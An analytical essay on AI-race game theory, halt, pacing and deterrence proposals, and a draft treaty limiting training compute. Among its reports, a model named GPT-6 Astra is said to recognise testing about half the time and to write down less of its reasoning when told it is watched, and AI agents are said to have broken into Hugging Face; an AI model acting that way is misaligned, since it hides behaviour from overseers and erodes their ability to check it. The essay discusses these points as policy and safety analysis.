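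Katzke and Futerman's example gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, holding back is the better choice as long as the other country is at least 11% likely to hold back too, so they say verification could be far from perfect. But the 11% depends on their choice to rate both holding back ten times as high as both racing, and they don't derive that ratio from evidence.

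Another of their examples shows how restraint can fail. Suppose the US government thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. A government that cares only about survival will then go ahead. If an agreement could cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10%, holding back would be safer.

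To achieve this, Katzke and Futerman rely on each side being able to see whether the other is complying, rather than on promises, because no penalty for breaking a promise matters much when survival is at stake. They also doubt that a treaty would need the airstrikes on illegal data centres that Yudkowsky has proposed, since fear of the conflict a race would bring might be enough.

### A worked example

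Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of two countries values winning the race safely at 1, a mutual halt at 0.7, losing to the rival at 0.2 and catastrophe at 0. Two racers have equal chances of winning, a country that races alone always wins, and any race, even with one racer, ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. Racing alone is then worth 1 − *d* on average, and halting alone is worth 0.2 × (1 − *d*). If both race, the average for each is 0.6 × (1 − *d*), because 0.6 is halfway between the values of winning and losing.

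| *d* | Race alone | Both halt | Both race | Halt alone | Confidence in the rival needed for halting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.18 | halting never pays |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 14% |

When *d* is 0.1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by racing whether the other halts (0.9 against 0.7) or races (0.54 against 0.18), so a halt needs enforcement. When *d* is 0.4, they are in an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 0.7*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 0.6*p* + 0.36(1 − *p*), so complying is better when *p* is above about 71%. The game changes at *d* = 0.3, where racing alone is worth as much as a mutual halt. Just above that point a halt is still fragile, since at *d* = 0.35 each country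 must be about 84% sure that the other will comply.

A halt can still hold in a prisoner's dilemma. At *d* = 0.1, a country that cheats successfully gets 0.9. If its rival notices early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms, the cheating country gets only 0.54, less than the 0.7 it had under the halt. Cheating is therefore worse than complying if the rival is more than about 56% likely to notice in time. A guaranteed penalty of more than 0.2 would have the same effect.

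The switch comes at 0.3 only because the example makes a halt worth 70% as much as winning. If a halt were worth 90% as much, the switch would come at 0.1. If it were worth 50% as much, the switch would come at 0.5, and at *d* = 0.1 both countries would prefer racing each other to halting together.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, expresses the same relationship as a ratio of how bad catastrophe is to how good winning is, both measured from a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If the two are equal, the switch comes at a 50% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, at 1%. The ratio in the table above is only about 2.3. The post treats nine as conservative because catastrophe probably means extinction. A commenter replied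 that a leader might also value winning enormously, for instance as a chance to escape death from old age.

The post is partly a response to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view Ash was criticising, building superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that stopped could not retaliate against one that secretly continued, so Ash thought a halt would make sense only if the risk of catastrophe were well above 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers that how bad it is to lose does not affect where the switch comes. This is correct, but how bad it is to lose does affect how much trust a halt requires. At *d* = 0.4, the confidence each country needs would rise from 71% to 75% if losing were as bad as catastrophe, and fall to 60% if losing were worth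 0.5.

### When the countries differ

The example assumes that both governments believe the same value of *d*. If one believes it is 0.4 and the other 0.1, the less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one, knowing this, will race too, because racing is then worth 0.36 to it and halting only 0.12. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent a voluntary halt, so it is important to know what leaders in Beijing and Washington think.

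Governments that agree about the danger may still each trust their own engineers more than their rival's. If each thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and its rival's has a 40% chance, each values racing alone at 0.9 and the halt at 0.7, so both race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' estimated chances of being safe, so the people who most fear catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Tan gives Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as examples of people who justify racing this way.

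A country with a large lead also has less to gain from a halt. In the example at *d* = 0.1, a country with more than a 72% chance of winning would rather race than join a halt that everyone obeyed. At *d* = 0.4, no lead would make racing preferable to such a halt, because even certain victory is worth only 0.6.

Similar arithmetic can discourage cheating, since a country that breaks a halt may still lose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe and a win worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating. Breaking an agreement would then look rational only to a country that put its odds of winning at about three to one or better. Evenly matched rivals are unlikely to be that confident, but a country that already leads and expects to go undetected for a year might be.

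*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), studies unequal rivals more closely. Two of its authors work with FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe but improves a country's chance of winning, and the result depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If the winner takes everything and the stronger side usually wins, their formulas imply that evenly matched countries will keep to a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

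The results change if one country is ahead. With odds of 88% to 12% in the leader's favor, and catastrophe between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses regardless and the other country races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It suggests that the country in second place may be harder to satisfy, because the leader has room to slow down and the follower sees its only chance to get ahead.

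In the model, two countries that pause still develop superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe, and one of them still wins. This is closer to very careful development than to giving up superintelligence for decades, so the model supports only limited conclusions about a halt.

The same is true of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, who work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In their model exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses only between normal and accelerated development. Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a cautious country beats one that accelerates, and *c* the cost to both of the extra danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

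(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in an assurance game if the inequality goes the other way. Suppose a cautious country has a 20% chance against one that accelerates. Caution can then be stable if the extra danger costs more than 30% of the difference between coming first and coming second.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Cooperation can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if careful development brings better returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Someone who expects superintelligence next year can't count on this, because few rounds would remain in which to earn those returns. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

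All these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out domestic contests, such as elections, which can reward leaders for choices that harm the country in the long run. The models also leave out the companies that are building the systems.

### Once a race is under way

Even in an assurance game, mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by stopping alone. At *d* = 0.8, each country gets only 0.12 if both race, but a country that stops while the other continues gets 0.04. Greater danger makes a mutual halt more attractive, but it does not make stopping first a better choice.

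Tan's reply, the most pessimistic of those published, builds on this fact. Suppose AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first, costs *I* to build, is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that does *D* of damage to each side. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

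Suppose, for example, that *V* is 10, *I* is 1, π is one half and *D* is 100. Deploying first is then worth −46 and coming second is worth −50, so a rational country deploys even though it expects disaster. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as *D* grows. Tan also expects that a smaller AI disaster would not frighten anyone into stopping, because the winner would still take everything.

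The cancellation depends on comparing only two possibilities, and somebody deploys in both. If nobody deployed, each side would get roughly 0, far better than −46. Tan recognises that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start racing, whereas the cancellation applies once each side assumes the other will accelerate. Companies in both countries are already competing, which fits Tan's starting point. But nobody has yet built superintelligence, and governments that could check on each other might still be able to stop together.

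Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay is the best-known case for racing, doubts that such an agreement would last. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. He thinks "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. This objection is stronger than the claim that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, because it also applies to an assurance game. If a country could go from compliance to superintelligence within months, its rivals would need to remain very confident that it was complying, and their confidence might not reach the required 71%.

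Tan thinks monitoring would help only part of the time. While inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from success, a country has time to be careful. Near the end, the weaker country might learn from the same inspections that it was about to lose, and rush out an unsafe system in response. An agreement would avoid this if it halted everyone far from superintelligence, but not if it let development continue up to the threshold.

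Tan proposes two remedies that would work together. One would require a developer to deposit a large sum in advance and forfeit it for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the full deposit for a global catastrophe is twice the cost to each side. Tan concedes that nobody could afford this, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help. The other remedy would make losing less frightening by promising the loser a share of the benefits. In the model, the share needed to remove the suicide region approaches one half as the cost of catastrophe increases. But a country with a decisive military advantage could refuse to pay, so the promise would mean little unless the loser could still enforce it.

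## The case for leading or pacing instead of halting

Few people who reject a halt think superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Most accept much of the argument for a halt but disagree about whether researchers can solve alignment in time, whether a lead over China would help, whether anyone could verify compliance with an agreement, or whether China would join one.

### National acceleration

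The fullest case for national acceleration is still Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, that automated AI research would soon turn it into superintelligence, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. He acknowledged the danger of losing control, and expected the first automated researchers to help solve alignment, but only if their developers had time to spare. He thought a long lead would provide that time. A two-year lead would let a country spend several months on safety at the critical moment, which would be impossible with a lead of two months. His plan depended on security as well as speed, because a rival that stole the model or its methods would erase the lead. He also expected the US government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028.

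Aschenbrenner agrees with halt advocates about when superintelligence is likely to arrive and about much of the danger. He disagrees with their claim that nobody will solve alignment in time, and he doubts that any agreement to stop would last.

His dates have held up well, since the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. But the long lead has not materialised. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated it at about six months. In September 2026, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Training on a rival's output, called distillation, lets a company copy abilities that the rival paid to develop. Competing private companies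 still do the work, so even a national lead would not give any one of them much time to spare.

American officials make a shorter argument. In June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He also ruled out a pause: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*). Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

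These remarks are about AI in general and don't mention alignment. Bloomberg thought Bessent was partly answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes. By 10 November his tone was milder. Ahead of Trump's next meeting with Xi, he said the two countries should reduce shared risks while they compete, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. He still wanted Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

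Opponents of an agreement also argue that nobody could verify compliance. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* compares a deal to slow AI with the Paris climate agreement. In its author's account, the United States promised immediate cuts under that agreement while China let its emissions rise until about 2030. Satellites can't observe progress in AI, and the author doubts that inspectors could verify what companies do in a country as large and closed as China. If they couldn't, a deal would slow only the United States.

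Halt advocates reply that building superintelligence first is only a win if the builder stays in control. If nobody can align a superintelligence, one built by either China or the United States would be a disaster for both countries. They also object to the assumption that China won't pause, since its choice may depend on what the United States offers.

Accelerationists can reasonably reply to this last objection that a government that stopped to find out what China would do might learn the answer too late. However, the United States could offer a mutual halt while continuing to build. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, suggest using the American lead as leverage in negotiations, so both groups see some value in a lead. They disagree about whether to use it to build superintelligence more carefully or to get everyone to stop. An accelerationist who thought alignment would take decades would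 have little reason to prefer building.

### Pacing

Advocates of pacing agree that the present speed is dangerous but want development to continue. In late July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to back an international effort to create the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed.

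The letter asks for the ability to slow down and leaves open when to use it, much like the off switch that Barnett and Scher want. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and the option to slow down is a good way to handle the risk. They are unsure how far these claims are true, so they recommend preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

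Amodei asked for more in an essay published on 12 September. He had opposed slowing down in 2023 because he saw no good use for the time. Studying alignment on the models of that period, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own, deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. His plan has three parts:

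- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that letting outsiders watch a company is not the same as slowing it down, and that coordination between American companies would also need the government to waive antitrust law.

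On 30 November Amodei answered some of that criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

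The benefits of AI matter to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt lasting decades might prevent AI from saving many lives. Rodriguez (2026) replies in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using today's models after companies stopped building stronger ones, and that existing systems could still transform science and medicine. That makes a halt less harmful, but a stronger model might still find cures that today's models can't.

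#### The waiting period

Under the speed limit, a company would wait after finishing a model before using it to improve future ones, but could use it for other purposes in the meantime. The aim is to give people time to study each new system before it contributes to the next. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Anthropic might lengthen this later. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and says it used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

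A wait of a given length slows progress more when models follow one another quickly. Suppose the next model takes six months to build, each model halves the time needed for the one after it, and nobody works during the wait. Ten models would then take just under 12 months with no waiting. Nine waits of 14 days would add about four months, while nine waits of 60 to 90 days would add 18 to 27 months. In practice the delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models. A 14-day wait would make little difference while each model takes months to build, but would slow progress noticeably if build times fell to a few weeks.

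#### How much time a lead can buy

American companies that slow down without China can't delay superintelligence by more than their lead. If the nearest Chinese company is six months behind and doesn't slow down, superintelligence arrives at most six months later than it otherwise would. Gaining Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires a longer lead, Chinese participation, or Chinese companies that depend so heavily on American methods that they slow down too.

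Amodei tries to get the longer lead through chip export controls, action against distillation and better security. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wants to keep the democracies' advantage "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei acknowledges. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that China would push the frontier much further if the United States stopped, so he considers the worry about China manageable.

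But it is hard to ask a rival for cooperation while trying to hold it back. Alberto reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the September essay as an attempt to restrain China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's plan with the "subversion" case in Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the leader slows down and the follower sprints to overtake it. In that model, the follower stops sprinting once it takes catastrophe more seriously. According to the article, cutting the follower's chip supply would not have the same effect. Chip controls could still work if they made the sprint too slow to overtake the leader, but pacing would then rely on containing China rather than on its consent.

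Amodei imagines four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he considers unlikely. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement, which he compares with the SALT agreements that capped Soviet and American missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference. But even Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's report, and Chinese companies seem unlikely to let foreigners publish more.

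#### OpenAI's limits

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company could pass each capability threshold only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reasons that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

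The thresholds need a measure, and OpenAI thinks the most promising is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th of *N* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is convenient because it gives one figure for very different models, but that figure depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Developers can also train a model to plan, use tools or break into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued more broadly that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing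 to a pause.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model. That might be a demanding condition. Safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released the model even though the testers had warned that they could not judge its safety. A strict monitoring rule might therefore have stopped development already, while a lenient one would have changed nothing.

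If applied strictly, OpenAI's rules would resemble the FLI statement's prohibition, which also lasts until people can show that superintelligence is safe. But FLI requires broad scientific consensus and public support. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but does not say who would decide whether a company's safeguards are sufficient.

#### The reply from halt advocates

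Miotti claims that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. Read charitably, he means that a slower schedule changes when superintelligence arrives but not whether anyone can control it. His colleague at ControlAI, Alex Amadori, made a related complaint about an earlier essay by Amodei in June, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The November waiting period restricts one part of development, but at present only inside Anthropic and only for two weeks.

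Pacing advocates can reply that extra time is useful if researchers learn from it, and even MIRI's team accepts this for a pause of about five years. Anthropic's August study of automated researchers supports the advocates, at least for problems that people can already measure. But one or two years might not reduce the risk enough, and neither of Amodei's essays estimates the risk that would remain.

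Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or of how he would find out if it couldn't. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, Amodei's real objection is about China, and progress on verification could change his mind. If not, his case depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence in alignment, and no treaty would satisfy him.

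Competition threatens pacing too. Any company that holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This is a good argument for requiring pacing by law rather than relying on companies' promises. An American law would stop American companies from undercutting each other, but it wouldn't stop foreign companies from undercutting them. A halt has the same weakness until other countries agree to it.

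### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the expectation that states won't trust each other enough to stop. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to start such a project.

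Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage. It could then secretly degrade a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. Alongside deterrence, they propose controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and continued competition in areas such as chipmaking.

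Advocates of deterrence agree with halt advocates that a superintelligence built in one country would threaten the others, but they disagree about enforcement. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, and that states would break a treaty that nobody could verify and that no threat of force supported. In their view, deterrence requires only fear on both sides, so it could work without a treaty or goodwill from China.

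Halt advocates would also use force as a last resort, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Their main objection is that sabotage is a poor substitute for a rule. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a standoff as high, partly because states would have to guess which project is forbidden. Every country could continue up to an unclear line, and an attack might only delay a project whose staff and methods survived. Katzke and Futerman's argument about racing also applies, since a state that expected to lose its data centres would have a reason to hide them.

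Recent evidence makes the timing problem look worse. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a rival that watched only for larger data centres would have missed it. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on spies inside the companies to detect such an acceleration, which may work well until the companies improve their security. Treaty inspectors who only counted chips would miss it too.

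Supporters of deterrence can answer that governments could start it tomorrow, while a treaty might take years. They can also treat deterrence as preparation for an agreement. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, take this approach in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira. They consider a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Instead, they expect an AI disaster, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people, to make Trump and Xi agree to stop. The United States would then need ways to make sure that China did stop, and Jeremie Harris says the technology for that does not yet exist.

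Jeremie Harris was asked whether the United States should have bombs ready for rogue data centres, and he replied that some things don't have to be said. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes the opposite view, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, because a rival can misjudge an unstated threat. The Harrises' plan also needs a disaster that frightens two governments but that people can recover from. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first serious failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone, including anyone who could negotiate.

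### A slower or joint project

Some people want an international agreement that would let development continue slowly under shared control. This is often called "Plan A", a name Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used in 2025 for the case in which governments have enough political will to end the race. Governments would sign a strong agreement, slow development for perhaps ten years and invest heavily in safety and security. Companies might continue separately under inspection, or governments might merge the companies' work into one project.

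In 2023 Miotti himself, with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis, proposed a version of the joint project called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, while its members enforced a moratorium on everyone else. Scher and colleagues also list a cautious, globally monitored project among the conditions for ending a halt. So supporters of Plan A and of a halt may agree about how superintelligence should eventually be built, but they disagree about whether to start building towards it before researchers have solved alignment.

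The best argument for beginning sooner is that researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to align them, and they would not have those systems under a halt. A slow project could raise capability in small steps, stop to study each new system, and go back if something went wrong. It would also give each member a share of the benefits, which might make the agreement easier to sign and less tempting to break.

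Halt advocates reply that small steps help only if failures appear before they become fatal. A joint project would still be trying to build a system that nobody knows how to control, and its governments might keep going because they had already spent so much. Success would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the project would have the overwhelming power that Katzke and Futerman fear one country's leaders would gain. Shared control would reduce that danger, provided no member could seize the system.

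The project would need at least as much verification as a halt, because inspectors would have to supervise the permitted work as well as find secret work elsewhere. Members that left would take trained researchers and advanced methods with them, so the time they would need to build superintelligence alone (their breakout time) would shrink as the project advanced. Plan A is therefore not obviously easier to achieve than a halt, even though governments would give up less.

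Plan A also has critics who think it gives up too much. One reader at Astral Codex Ten complained that slowing down would delay useful inventions for no reason while fertility and productivity are declining. Another wanted more thought about what the agreement would do if self-improvement stalled, in which case the controls might hold back ordinary progress for years to prevent something that was not imminent. Another commenter answered that AI could still concentrate power in very few hands without a machine takeover.

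### Positions by premise

The table simplifies each position to what its holders say or what their proposal requires.

| Position | Arrival soon | Alignment tractable in time | Value of a lead | Verification feasible | China's cooperation likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (MIRI, ControlAI) | Plausible, but not essential | No, perhaps not for decades | Leverage for negotiation | Yes, if intrusive enough | Possible, from self-interest |
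| Acceleration (Aschenbrenner) | Yes | Yes, with a long lead | Decisive | Too weak to prevent breakout | No |
| Acceleration (US officials) | Not stated | Not addressed | Decisive | Not stated | On incidents and testing, but not on a pause |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Yes | Yes, with an extra year or two | Gives room to slow down | Inside companies, but hard between states | On narrow limits, but a full pause is unlikely |
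| Capability limits (OpenAI) | Approaching | Threshold by threshold | Important, but no single winner | Needs a shared measure | Not addressed |
| Deterrence (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Plausible | Uncertain | Invites sabotage | By espionage, not by treaty alone | Not needed |
| Slow or joint project ("Plan A") | Plausible | Yes, with about ten years | Something to trade for an agreement | Required | Required |

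## What the proposed treaties would prohibit and how they would be enforced

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft agreement that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues modelled many of its fifteen articles on arms-control treaties, and they expect negotiators to revise its numbers. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website. The November draft gives the United States and China much more power than the earlier one. That may make it easier for them to accept, but it makes the agreement harder to enforce against either country.

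### Limits on training

Countries that joined would promise not to build superintelligence and not to let anyone within their borders build it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute:

- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Further training of an existing model, known as post-training, would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP.
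- Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval in advance.

Officials would presume that anyone who broke these limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

The table compares the limits with real models. The last column shows how long the same amount of computing would take on sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep in one place without inspections, if the chips ran at half their top speed for AI work. The longer times only illustrate scale, because sixteen chips could not train the largest models in practice.

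| | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed above | 10²² | 7 days |
| Limit on post-training | 10²³ | 10 weeks |
| Limit on new models | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | More than 10²⁵ | More than 20 years |
| Largest training runs of 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 years |

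The limit on new models is low enough that Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it in mid-2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risks and imposes extra safety duties. MIRI would ban new training at a tenth of that level. People could keep using the older models, partly because anyone can already download many of them.

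MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for setting the limits low, in large part because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and also because of algorithmic progress. One reader objected that the limits could be looser because far larger models had not caused a catastrophe. They still haven't, but that was more reassuring before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

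The limit on post-training could be broken using chips that nobody inspects. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for inspection at sixteen H100s partly because that many chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secretly training a new model impractical. But the same chips would pass the post-training limit in ten weeks. Scher and colleagues say officials might need to lower the threshold to eight chips, which would lengthen that time to about five months.

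For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, let officials examine its data under supervision and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either government could block such a run in any member country. In the earlier version, an international agency would have reviewed these runs, and a developer could have gone ahead if the agency hadn't replied within 30 days. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

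### Control of chips and research

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

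Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The United States and China could jointly cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement.

Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. If they couldn't tell, the chips would have to be turned off. This rule may prove much more disruptive than Scher and colleagues expected. In August 2025 they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so letting people run them seemed fairly safe. METR's findings at Anthropic make that doubtful for the strongest models of late 2026. Unless inspectors could tell what those models were working on, the rule could shut down services that millions of people use.

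Controlling chips would not be enough for long, because algorithms keep improving. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across scattered computers. Officials would allow some of this research under supervision and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The boundary is hard to draw, since a better way to train a medical model might improve other models too, and MIRI's team has not settled the details.

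American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the number being observed could be much larger.

A government could abuse these powers by using the monitoring of researchers to intimidate critics, or its control of chips to decide who may use AI. Scher and colleagues accept that risk and suggest reducing it with narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence, with little public oversight.

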